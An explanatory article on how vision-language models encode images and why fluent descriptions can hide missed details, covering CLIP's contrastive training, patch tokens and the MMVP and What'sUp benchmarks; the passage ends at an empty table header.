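# Fluent image descriptions and non-humanlike visual encodings in vision-language models

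## How a vision-language model turns an image into words

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Chatbots that accept photographs are built around one. Given a snapshot of a dog in a garden, such a chatbot will usually write a good paragraph about it, describing a young white terrier with brown ears and a red collar, a fence behind it, and low evening sun. If it is then asked, "Is the dog facing left or right?", it may name the wrong side. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) includes this question among 300 plain questions about details in photographs that VLMs might miss. Anybody who could write that paragraph from the photograph could also say which way the dog was facing. The model's mistake is easier to understand after seeing how it processes the photograph.

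### From patches to words

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called features. A connector converts the features into a language model's input format. A language decoder, a language model much like those behind text-only chatbots, processes the converted features together with the user's question and generates the answer. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) describe this design in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*.

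The encoder first cuts the image into small square patches. The models trained in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) divide an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. Each patch holds 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels, three colours). The encoder multiplies these values by a learned matrix to get one vector, then adds a code for the patch's position in the grid. At this point each vector describes only its own patch, such as a bit of fur or grass.

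The patches then exchange information through a step called attention. From every vector the encoder computes three others by means of learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of a patch's query with the keys of all the patches, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and gives the patch the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

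Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all patches, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns scores into weights. The encoder repeats this over many layers (27 in the one that Brown and colleagues used). By the end, the vector for a patch on the dog's ear can carry information about the whole head, and perhaps about where the head points. These final vectors are the patch tokens. The information they contain depends on what the training rewarded, and no engineer chooses it.

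The connector is small, often a single linear layer or a two-layer network. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the connector in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, a vector of the length the decoder uses. The Qwen team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of mostly captioned images and text in images, while keeping the encoder and decoder fixed. They then trained all three together.

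The decoder now has a row of vectors in front of it, some from the image and some from the words of the question, and it does what language models do, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on VLMs, gives the formula for text alone and notes that a VLM makes the same prediction depend on the image as well. With $\mathbf{v}$ for the visual tokens and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ for the words of the answer, and leaving out the question to keep the line short:

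$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n\mid \mathbf{v})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid \mathbf{v},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

After "The dog is facing", the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "left" and "right". If "left" gets 0.52 and "right" gets 0.48, a decoder that always picks the most probable token writes "left", just as it would if "left" had 0.99, so the wording doesn't show how uncertain the choice was.

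The formula also shows why a long, fluent description is hard to interpret. The model predicts each word from both the image and the earlier words, and the earlier words alone narrow down the next word considerably. After "a terrier with a red", a language model would give "collar" a high probability even without a picture.

The image usually comes before the question, and Liu and colleagues point out that in most decoders a token can attend only to the tokens before it. The visual tokens therefore do not depend on the question. The model computes their keys and values once and stores them, and the question's tokens then attend to these stored vectors. A question about the dog's direction does not make the encoder process the photograph again, so the stored vectors must already contain the direction and the decoder must be able to extract it.

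### What matching captions rewards

Whether the direction exists depends largely on how the encoder was trained. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, set the pattern. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network outputs a single vector, and training pushes an image's vector towards that of its caption.

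The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

Training goes in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The true pairs are those with $i=j$, and the other $N^2-N$ combinations are wrong. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

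$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image $i$ is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when the caption is much closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature, $\tau$, sets how much more heavily the loss penalizes wrong pairs that are close together than wrong pairs that are far apart. CLIP learns it along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

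CLIP's developers first trained a system to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned too slowly to scale up. CLIP only has to predict "which text as a whole" belongs to which image. This easier task made CLIP practical, but it may also cause the problem with the dog.

Suppose the photograph came with the caption "our terrier enjoying the garden". Hardly any other captions in the batch will mention a terrier, and even fewer will mention a terrier in a garden. An encoder that registers the dog and the garden can already pick out the right caption. Registering which way the dog faces would help only if the caption mentioned it and another caption in the batch were otherwise almost the same. Nearly every caption that anyone would write for the photograph would also fit its mirror image.

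Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.3 to the image and every wrong one has a similarity of 0.1. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that value, each wrong caption has $e^{-20}$ times the weight of the right one, or about two billionths, and the image's term in the loss is roughly 0.00007. Encoding the direction of the dog could lower the loss by no more than that.

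The training objective gives a reason to expect an encoder to neglect detail, but nothing in the formula penalizes keeping it. Many captions mention a number, a colour, the words on a sign or the left-hand side of something, and a detail can also survive because the network needs it to work out something else. Only measurement can show how much detail an encoder neglects. *Eyes Wide Shut?* looks for this neglect using CLIP-blind pairs, which are two visibly different images with nearly the same CLIP vectors.

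Later encoders changed only part of this training method. SigLIP, the most common successor, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, according to *Firebolt-VL* (2026), which builds on SigLIP. The sigmoid classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP ranks it against the rest of the batch. SigLIP still compares a whole caption with a whole image, so the argument about gist also applies here. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to predict the caption's words one after another, a task similar to the one OpenAI gave up. If a caption says "facing left", the encoder has to predict the word "left", but most captions of dogs don't mention which way the dog is facing.

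### One summary vector or hundreds of patch tokens

The CLIP loss compares one vector per image, called the pooled embedding. CLIP produces this summary of the whole picture by combining information from all positions. In some versions, an attention layer does this, giving some positions more weight than others. A search engine that uses CLIP to match photographs with a typed phrase needs only this vector for each photograph.

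Most VLMs pass the patch tokens to the decoder instead of the pooled embedding, which gives it far more numbers per image. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), on a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, reports that one common version of SigLIP uses a grid of 27 by 27 patches, which produces 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers each. That makes about 840,000 numbers per image, compared with 1,152 for a single summary vector of the same width. The model's developers kept the full grid because their images, such as screenshots of program code, have text spread across the whole frame.

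Pooling can therefore hide a difference that the patch tokens contain. If pooling were a plain average and each patch vector described only its own contents, swapping a cup on the left of a table with a plate on the right would change the grid in two places but leave the average the same. Real pooling is less crude, but it still has to compress a whole scene into one vector. CLIP will have trouble matching two images to different captions when their pooled embeddings are almost identical, but a VLM may still receive different inputs for them.

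CLIP's loss does not score the patch tokens directly. Training shapes them only through what they contribute to the summary, so they may keep fine detail or lose it.

The connector also affects what reaches the decoder. In the models of *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), it packs the 729 tokens from each square tile of an image into 243 tokens three times as wide, which only rearranges the numbers. A large image can take up to twelve tiles and a thumbnail, or 3,159 tokens in total. A connector that merges neighbouring features through a learned network, as in Qwen3-VL, may lose information. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 limits the number of visual tokens per image, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists settings from 70 to 1,120.

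### The encoders in current models

In 2024, *Eyes Wide Shut?* described CLIP as the encoder that most open VLMs used. Encoders now vary more. Brown and colleagues report that most models use an encoder already trained for another purpose, such as CLIP, its descendant SigLIP 2 (which learned from 40 billion image-text samples) or Meta's Perception Encoder. Some developers freeze this encoder and others keep training it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes one model of each kind, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. The model page for *MoonViT V2* explains that the encoder in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 instead starts from random weights and learns together with the decoder, by next-word prediction.

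| Model | Vision encoder | How the encoder learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP, 400 million parameters | beforehand, then frozen | *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* |
| InternVL3-14B | InternViT, 300 million | beforehand, then jointly with the decoder | *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2, 300 or 400 million | beforehand, then jointly with the decoder | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
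| Gemma 4, except the 12B model | Vision Transformer, 150 or 550 million | frozen while the decoder trained | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K3 | MoonViT-V2, about 400 million | from scratch with the decoder | *MoonViT V2* |
| Gemma 4 12B | none | no separate encoder | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |

The last row shows a newer design with no separate visual encoder. Gemma 4 12B multiplies raw image patches by a single matrix and passes the result directly to the decoder. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, was also released without an encoder, although its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, conclude that the first layers of the decoder take over the visual encoding in such models, which leaves no clear boundary between the part that encodes the image and the part that writes the text.

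Language plays a part in training nearly all of these encoders. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) considered DINOv3, which learned from images without any text, but preferred a version of the Perception Encoder already aligned with language, because the decoder was slow to learn from DINOv3's features. So training often pushes an encoder towards what people put into words well before a decoder is attached.

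The companies behind the leading closed models do not disclose their encoders, and they disclose little about design in general. For example, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* leaves the type and size of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blank in its comparison of leading models. Outsiders can study closed models only through their answers, so anyone who wants to look at the features has to work with open models.

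### What sharing a concept would take

Some researchers hope that networks trained on enough human data come to share human concepts, an idea related to what others call representational convergence. If they did, a person could tell a machine in ordinary words what to look for or leave alone, and trust it to apply those words to the same things the person would. Fluent description looks like evidence for this, because an assistant that writes "a terrier in a garden" under the right photographs, and no others, seems to have the concepts of terrier and garden.

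In Vo's textbook, an image and its caption both arise from one underlying state of the world, $Z$, and a VLM learns a "shared hidden representation" of that state. But a caption contains far less information about $Z$ than a photograph does. For example, "a terrier in a garden" is true whether the terrier faces left or right, though these are different states of the world. Training an image encoder to agree with captions therefore ensures a shared representation only of the distinctions that the captions make. The decoder has usually learned from text to use "left" and "right" fluently before it receives any images, so a sensible sentence that uses either word is weak evidence of what the visual features encode.

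A model and people share a visual concept when they group and distinguish images in the same way, beyond using the same word. A model that shared the concept "facing left" with people would distinguish the photograph of the dog from its mirror image. It would also ignore what people ignore here, such as the dog's breed, the light, the dog's size in the frame and the side on which its lead hangs. If the dogs in the training pictures mostly walked ahead of their owners, a model could get the direction right by locating the person, but this method would fail on a picture of a dog alone.

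The model should also be able to use the distinction in tasks it has not practised. Somebody who understands that one dog faces left and another faces right can work out whether the two are looking at each other, or which side of a page to put a picture on so that the dog looks towards the text. A model that can only answer one question, in the form used in training, has a narrower ability.

A model can share human concepts to different degrees. People disagree about borderline cases of most concepts, and a model may share their concept of "dog" but not of "left". It may also distinguish left from right but be unable to put the difference into words.

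### Three explanations of a wrong answer

When the assistant gets the direction wrong, at least three things may have happened.

The encoder may have lost the information, which is called a representation failure. Let $f(I)$ be the features that a VLM extracts from image $I$. If $f(I)$ were exactly the same for the photograph and its mirror image, the decoder would receive the same input and assign the same probabilities to its answers. If it always chose the most likely word, it would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. A larger language model or a better question could not fix this, so the encoder would have to be replaced or trained further. Real features are rarely identical, though, and the decoder may be able to use even a small difference, so whether information is "lost" depends partly on how hard it is to recover.

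Alternatively, the features may hold the direction but the answer does not reflect it, which is a utilisation failure. Liu and colleagues argue that this happens because visual information is present inside the language model but does not reach the output. The remedy is to train the decoder to use the information it receives. This reverses the usual worry about shared concepts, because the features are richer than the description and someone who judged the model by its words would underestimate it.

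The third possibility is that the answer came from a language prior, an expectation based on text or common knowledge rather than on the image. A decoder asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has can say "four" without using the photograph, and it will be right for nearly every dog but wrong for one that has lost a leg. Because priors are so often correct, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the image, and a test that shows only four-legged dogs measures very little about vision.

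*Eyes Wide Shut?* also considers whether such errors originate in vision, language or the alignment between them, and suggests that the visual representations may be the source. These causes can also combine. A model's prior expectations may fill in information that the encoder missed or override information that the features contain, and the wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Showing that an answer came from expectation therefore does not establish what the features contain. That requires examining the features directly and specifying where in the model they were examined, because a connector can discard information that the encoder kept.

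## Image pairs that the CLIP encoder scores as nearly identical

The question about the dog comes from a benchmark of image pairs that have nearly identical pooled embeddings in CLIP. Tong and colleagues looked for such pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* because if two images look different but get almost the same vector, at least one of the vectors must leave something out. Every VLM built on CLIP could then lack the same information. Later in 2024, a second group tested the same encoder and reached a different conclusion about where the information is lost. The models in both papers are now old, but the disagreement is about method and is relevant to any encoder.

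### Finding the pairs

Searching a large collection for such pairs requires an automatic measure of how different two images look. Tong and colleagues used a second encoder, Meta's DINOv2, which was trained on images alone and so did not learn from captions which details to ignore. They computed both encoders' vectors for pictures from ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs) and LAION-Aesthetics (pictures from the web). They called two images a CLIP-blind pair if the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.95 in CLIP (an angle of less than about 18 degrees) and below 0.6 in DINOv2 (more than about 53 degrees).

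The researchers then went through pairs by eye, picked out the detail that CLIP seemed to have missed, and wrote a two-option question about it. One question asks whether a butterfly's wings are closer to open or closed. The resulting Multimodal Visual Patterns benchmark (MMVP) has 150 pairs and 300 questions. Both images in a pair come with the same question but have different right answers. Four volunteers answered the questions in random order and got 95.7% of them right on average.

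### Why the benchmark scores pairs

A model gets a point on MMVP only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair. If it sees one dog facing left and another facing right, and answers "left" both times, it gets one of the two questions right but no point. A model that did this throughout the benchmark would get 50% of the questions right and none of the pairs. A model that guessed at random would also get about 50% of the questions right, but it would get about 25% of the pairs (½ × ½). *ESC* (2026), which uses MMVP as one of its tests, points out that this design checks for reliance on language priors. A prior depends only on the question, so on its own it produces the same answer for both images and scores no points.

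The two scores together are more informative than either alone. Let $q$ be the share of pairs with both answers right and $w$ the share with both wrong. In the remaining pairs the model gave the same answer twice, so exactly one was right. The share of questions answered correctly, $a$, is then

$$a = q + \frac{1-q-w}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = 1 + q - 2a$$

Since $w$ can't be negative, $q$ is at least $2a-1$. People who answer 95.7% of the questions correctly therefore get at least 91.4% of the pairs right.

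GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model in late 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right. Google's Gemini also beat the 25% expected from guessing, but every other model that Tong and colleagues tested fell below it, including LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open VLM that has CLIP as its encoder. *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 got 61.7% of questions and 25.3% of pairs right. Those scores imply that the model usually failed to respond to the difference between the images, giving the same answer twice for 109 pairs. When its answers differed, it got both right for 38 pairs and both wrong for only three, whereas a guesser would have got about as many pairs entirely wrong as entirely right.

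### Nine patterns, and what larger encoders did with them

To see what kinds of detail CLIP misses, Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions and options and asked for general patterns. It returned nine:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- positional and relational context
- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
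- text
- viewpoint and perspective

A second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests CLIP-type encoders on these patterns without a language decoder. It has 15 image pairs for each pattern. Each pair has two short descriptions, and the encoder must match both to the right images.

The original CLIP, with 428 million parameters, matched 19.3% of the pairs. A version from the EVA project with about 5 billion parameters matched 33.3%, while a SigLIP model a sixth of that size matched 37.8%. The best score was 39.3%. Tong and colleagues concluded that more parameters and more data had helped with only two of the nine patterns, "colour and appearance" and "state and condition". On orientation, no encoder matched more than four of the 15 pairs.

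The scores for single patterns are unreliable, though. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against reading them individually, because one pair moves a score by 6.67 points. The original CLIP's score on colour fell from 53.3% to 20.0% when the input images grew from 224 to 336 pixels on a side. That is a difference of five pairs, and it is hard to explain as a real loss of colour vision. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) lists an average of 18.5% instead of 19.3% for the smaller-image version of CLIP, and a single orientation pair accounts for the whole difference. The finding that none of the ten encoders matched even 40% of the pairs is much more reliable than the count of two patterns.

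*un2CLIP* (2025) notes that the pairs were collected adversarially against the original CLIP. This also makes comparisons between CLIP and its successors less reliable, since another encoder could have just as many gaps and score better only because nobody searched for them.

### Do the encoder's failures carry over?

Tong and colleagues next compared CLIP's and VLMs' scores on each pattern. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, another open VLM built on CLIP. They read this as a sign that weaknesses in the encoder pass into the VLM. That is plausible given how VLMs are designed, since a decoder can't recover information it never received.

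With only nine patterns, however, a measured correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. Google's Bard and Gemini, whose encoders were undisclosed, also had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, while GPT-4V had one of 0.31. Bard and Gemini may have used something like CLIP. Alternatively, some patterns may be harder for every model because captions and instruction data rarely mention them, in which case the encoder and the decoder would fail on the same questions for separate reasons.

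The researchers also tried to rule out the language side as the source of the errors. GPT-4V scored 38.7% originally, 40.3% with the order of the options swapped, and 37.3% with numbers in place of the letters (a) and (b). They inferred that the fault was in vision. The test does exclude a habit of choosing the first option or a particular letter, but not a utilisation failure, which would also produce steady scores when the options were reshuffled.

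### What DINOv2 features gained and cost

If CLIP drops details that DINOv2 keeps, feeding DINOv2's features to the decoder should help. Tong and colleagues tested this on the first LLaVA model by adding the two encoders' features in varying proportions (additive mixture of features). With CLIP alone, the model got 5.5% of MMVP pairs right. With three-quarters DINOv2, it got 18.7%, the best of the seven mixtures, but its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 81.8 to 75.8. With DINOv2 alone, it got 13.4% of pairs right and scored 68.5 on instruction following.

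A second method places the patch tokens of both encoders next to each other in spatial order instead of adding their vectors. This doubles the number of visual tokens. With this method, LLaVA reached 16.7% on MMVP with no loss in following instructions. In LLaVA-1.5, at the higher image resolution, it raised the score from 24.7% to 31.3%. However, the score on questions about text in photographs dropped from 61.3 to 58.7, and the score on MMBench, a general test, dropped from 67.7 to 65.4. Replacing DINOv2 with MAE, an encoder that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, gave nearly the same gain, so the benefit doesn't depend on using DINOv2, the model that had selected the pairs.

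Later work confirms that DINOv2 has drawbacks as a VLM's only encoder. *Mind the Heads* (2026) found it far weaker in that role than SigLIP 2 at equal resolution, especially at reading text. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) kept CLIP and trained its embeddings to align with DINOv2's. This raised the MMVP-VLM scores of three CLIP models by 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four image pairs each.

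In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the first LLaVA got 6.0% of MMVP pairs right with CLIP at 336 pixels, and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% with CLIP at the same resolution. The paper gives this comparison little attention. LLaVA-1.5 had a newer decoder and larger, more varied training data. It gained almost 19 points without DINOv2, more than any mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 features gained on the first LLaVA. This suggests that much of the error that seemed to come from CLIP arose in later parts of the model.

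### The same encoder with a decoder attached

Li, Koh and Du tested this suspicion directly. LLaVA-1.5's developers left its CLIP encoder frozen, so CLIP's own matching and LLaVA-1.5's answers start from the same network, and any difference between them must arise after the encoder.

Li, Koh and Du's main test was What'sUp, which Amita Kamath and colleagues released in 2023. It has 820 staged photographs of household objects in which only the arrangement changes. For example, a dog is placed to the left of a table, to the right of it, on it or under it. Every pair of objects appears in every arrangement, so knowing that cups usually stand on tables doesn't help. Li, Koh and Du split the photographs into pairs and scored them as in MMVP, where guessing would score 25%.

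On the left/right pairs of the first set, CLIP got 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. That second figure comes from scores calculated from LLaVA-1.5's output probabilities, to match how CLIP is scored. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote its answers out, it did slightly better:

| Arrangement | Average CLIP similarity of the two images | CLIP, pairs right | LLaVA-1.5, pairs right (written answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
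| Left/right, first set | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| On/under, first set | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% |
| Left/right, second set | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% |
| Front/behind, second set | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% |

The formula also explains why CLIP's 1.9% is far below guessing. CLIP chose the right caption for 49.0% of the single images, so it must have given both images the same caption in about 94% of the pairs, as the model that always answers "left" does. Two nearly identical vectors lead to different captions only if the boundary between "left" and "right" runs through the narrow gap between them.

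LLaVA-1.5 was almost perfect on the left/right pairs with an embedding similarity of 0.995 and did worst on the on/under pairs. If similar embeddings caused its errors, it should have done worst on the pairs with the most similar embeddings. Four rows are too few to establish a trend, but the left/right row is enough to show that high similarity doesn't always cause failure.

Some results also pointed to problems in the decoders. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the on/under pairs dropped sharply when the instruction at the end of the question changed from "Choose from the two options" to "Answer on or under". The instruction doesn't affect the image features, so these extra errors are utilisation failures. Phi-3-V, another VLM with a frozen encoder, got every left/right pair right but only 13.7% of the front/behind pairs. Li, Koh and Du wanted to know what a decoder could extract, so they used the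 best wording they found for each model. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how a model performs with a user's own wording.

Li, Koh and Du tried to improve CLIP's matching with further training but had little success. They cite an estimate that words for spatial relations occur in less than 0.22% of LAION-2B, a dataset of web images and captions, whereas about 1% of LLaVA-1.5's training samples contain phrases with "left" or "right". They fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's data, then added wrong captions with the two words swapped, then replaced the text encoder with one made from the much larger Llama 2. Pair accuracy on the first left/right set stayed between 1.0% and 2.9%. Unfreezing the image encoder of a SigLIP model didn't help much either. They suspect that the problem lies in comparing one summary of an image with one summary of a text, though they could not train such encoders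 from scratch or with very large batches.

They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only CLIP's pooled vector as visual input, in place of the usual 576 patch tokens, and retrained a normal version for comparison. The normal version got 68.9% of the What'sUp pairs right, and the pooled version got 8.7%. The decoder and its training data were the same, so the patch tokens must carry most of the spatial information that LLaVA-1.5 uses. The pooled vector seems to hold little information about left and right that a decoder can learn to use, so whether CLIP "loses" this information depends on which of its outputs one examines.

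### Similar vectors can hold a clear difference

Even for a single vector, cosine similarity is a weak test of whether information is present. Li, Koh and Du give a small example:

$$x=(10,\,11,\,12),\qquad y=(12,\,11,\,10),\qquad \cos(x,y)=\frac{361}{365}\approx 0.989$$

The vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) count as nearly the same under the rule used to select CLIP-blind pairs. But a decoder can separate them every time by subtracting the third number from the first, which gives −2 for one and +2 for the other. The vectors look alike because both are close to (11, 11, 11). Subtracting that shared part leaves (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Two photographs of the same dog beside the same table also have a lot in common, and the cosine mostly measures that. A network with several layers can learn to discount the shared part and amplify the rest, provided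 the difference is consistent from image to image.

In another experiment, they trained LLaVA-1.5 to output a single vector for an image and compared that vector with captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. The model got 30.0% of MMVP pairs right when the prompt included the question and 9.3% when it didn't, compared with 14.0% for CLIP. So a single vector compared by cosine similarity can separate some of these pairs if the model is given the question. CLIP encodes each image without a question, and a vector meant to suit every caption will often omit the detail a user asks about.

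A CLIP-blind pair doesn't prove that a VLM fails to represent the difference between the two images. The patch tokens may still encode the difference, and even the pooled vector may encode it in a way that cosine similarity obscures.

### The MMVP pairs that still fail

Li, Koh and Du had to explain why LLaVA-1.5 still did badly on MMVP. In their final comparison, again scored from output probabilities and with some of the benchmark's labels corrected, it got 36.0% of the pairs right, against 14.0% for CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 did clearly better than CLIP with the same encoder, but far worse than humans.

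Some of the shortfall is neglect of the image. They tried a decoding method called M3ID, which computes the scores for the next token twice, with the image ($l_c$) and without it ($l_u$), and strengthens the difference:

$$l_c + \frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{e^{-\lambda t}}\,(l_c - l_u)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the token in the answer. At the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.15$, the multiplier is about 0.16 for the first token and 3.5 for the tenth, so the image counts for more as the answer gets longer. The method applies only where the model's most likely token has a probability below 0.6. It raised the written-answer score from 25.3% to 31.3%, or nine more pairs, without changing the encoder. Adding DINOv2's tokens had also brought a larger LLaVA-1.5 to 31.3%.

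They then relaxed the scoring so that a model passes a pair if it gives an answer a higher probability for the image where that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 for the dog facing left and 0.6 for the dog facing right. It will write "left" for both and get no point on MMVP, but it passes under the relaxed rule. Guessing now passes 50% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5 passed 73.3% and CLIP 64.0%.

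These figures also suggest that the reply covers only about half the benchmark. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 ordered some share $k$ of the pairs correctly because of what it received and guessed on the rest. Then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.733$, so $k$ is about 0.47. For the remaining pairs, roughly half the benchmark, the output contains no evidence that the needed detail got through. The encoder may have lost it, as Tong and colleagues proposed, or the connector or decoder may have. Output scores can't separate these cases, but probes of the encoder's features are better suited to doing so.

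What'sUp also tests an easy kind of left-right distinction. To tell whether a dog is left of a table, a decoder needs to find which patches contain each object, and each patch carries a code for its position. Which way the dog faces depends on how its head and body are arranged, perhaps within a handful of patches, so success at the first task is little evidence of success at the second. The strongest evidence against the claim that CLIP is blind to such differences therefore comes from a spatial distinction that the grid of patches helps to preserve. Whether CLIP encodes the orientations tested in MMVP remains open.

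### Whether DINOv2 can stand in for people

The search relies on DINOv2 to identify images that differ. This hardly matters for the 150 pairs in MMVP, because the researchers inspected the pairs themselves and the volunteers then answered nearly all the questions correctly, which shows that people can see the differences.

The number of CLIP-blind pairs in a collection doesn't measure how often CLIP departs from human vision, because the search compares CLIP with DINOv2 rather than with people. The search misses pairs that people would find obviously different if DINOv2 also scores them as similar. It may also include pairs that DINOv2 separates because of a texture or background that people would ignore. The two thresholds don't mark equal steps of visual difference either, since a similarity of 0.6 in one encoder has no fixed relation to 0.95 in another.

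Embedding distance is generally a rough substitute for human judgment. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared several embedding models that handle both text and images with people's judgments of which items were more alike. On comparisons between images, the models agreed with people 58.5% to 63.5% of the time, with a margin of about ten points either way because there were only 100 such comparisons. The result doesn't transfer directly to DINOv2, which works on images alone, but it does make it unsafe to assume without checking that an encoder's distances match people's.

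In the results on mixed features, LLaVA with DINOv2 as its only encoder got just 13.4% of the MMVP pairs right, even though those pairs were selected for being far apart in DINOv2's features. Wide separation wasn't enough to produce right answers here, and right answers were still possible in What'sUp when the features were nearly identical.

### Encoders and assistants since 2024

Later encoders do better on MMVP-VLM, often because their training rewards keeping detail. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) retrains CLIP so that an image generator can rebuild the picture from its features, which the generator couldn't do if the features left out details such as which way a dog faces. All six retrained CLIP models improved. Embedding models built from full VLMs have scored even higher. *Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained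 Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings* (2026) found that every one it tested beat the CLIP-type models, and its own model scored 61.5%, compared with the best 2024 score of 39.3%.

Some newer MMVP scores for assistants can't be compared directly with GPT-4V's 38.7%, which is a pair score. *ThinkMorph* (Gu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 86.33%, which must be for single questions, because 259 correct answers out of 300 make 86.33%, while 150 pairs can produce 86.00% or 86.67% but nothing in between. Several scores in a table in *Visual-OPSD* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) must also be for single questions, although the table labels MMVP as having 150 items. Given the single-question accuracy $a$, the formula for $w$ still limits the pair score to between $2a-1$ and $a$.

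| | Questions right | Pairs right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.7% | 25.3% (measured) | Li, Koh and Du |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.7% | 55–78% | *Visual-OPSD* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.0% | 60–80% | *Visual-OPSD* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 61–80% | Gu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.0% | 64–82% | Gu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 69–85% | Gu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 86.3% | 73–86% | Gu and colleagues |
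| People | 95.7% | 91–96% | *Eyes Wide Shut?* |

Even at the bottom of its range, GPT-5 answers nearly twice as many pairs correctly as GPT-4V did. It still made about three times as many mistakes as the volunteers, on questions written to be easy. If these models mostly give the same answer for both images when they err, as LLaVA-1.5 did, their true pair scores are near the bottom of their ranges. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. MMVP has been public since early 2024, so its images or questions may have been in some models' training data.

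The encoder may not account for all of this progress. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Bagel-7B, an open model that can both read and draw images, to reason in words before answering, which raised its MMVP score from 70.3% to 76.3%. A version that also drew intermediate pictures, such as an enlarged detail, reached 82.7%. But when Li, Gao and colleagues tested a trained model of this kind with drawing turned off, it scored 79.0%, compared with 78.3% with drawing on. The training had improved how the model used the original image, and the extra pictures weren't supplying missing detail when it answered. Fine-tuning may also have changed the visual features.

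## Tests of counting, orientation and fine detail

MMVP was built by searching for images that an encoder confuses. Other researchers start with a task people find easy, such as counting a few circles or following a line, then make or collect pictures for it and check what models answer. These tests cover more kinds of error than MMVP, and the newest have been run on the leading models of late 2026.

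### Simple shapes drawn close together

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduces BlindTest, a benchmark inspired by the optometrist's eye chart. Its seven tasks use computer-drawn lines, circles, squares and letters on a plain background. The questions, such as whether two circles overlap or which letter of a word has a red ring around it, require almost no knowledge of the world. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored circles and pentagons separately in one task.

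| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
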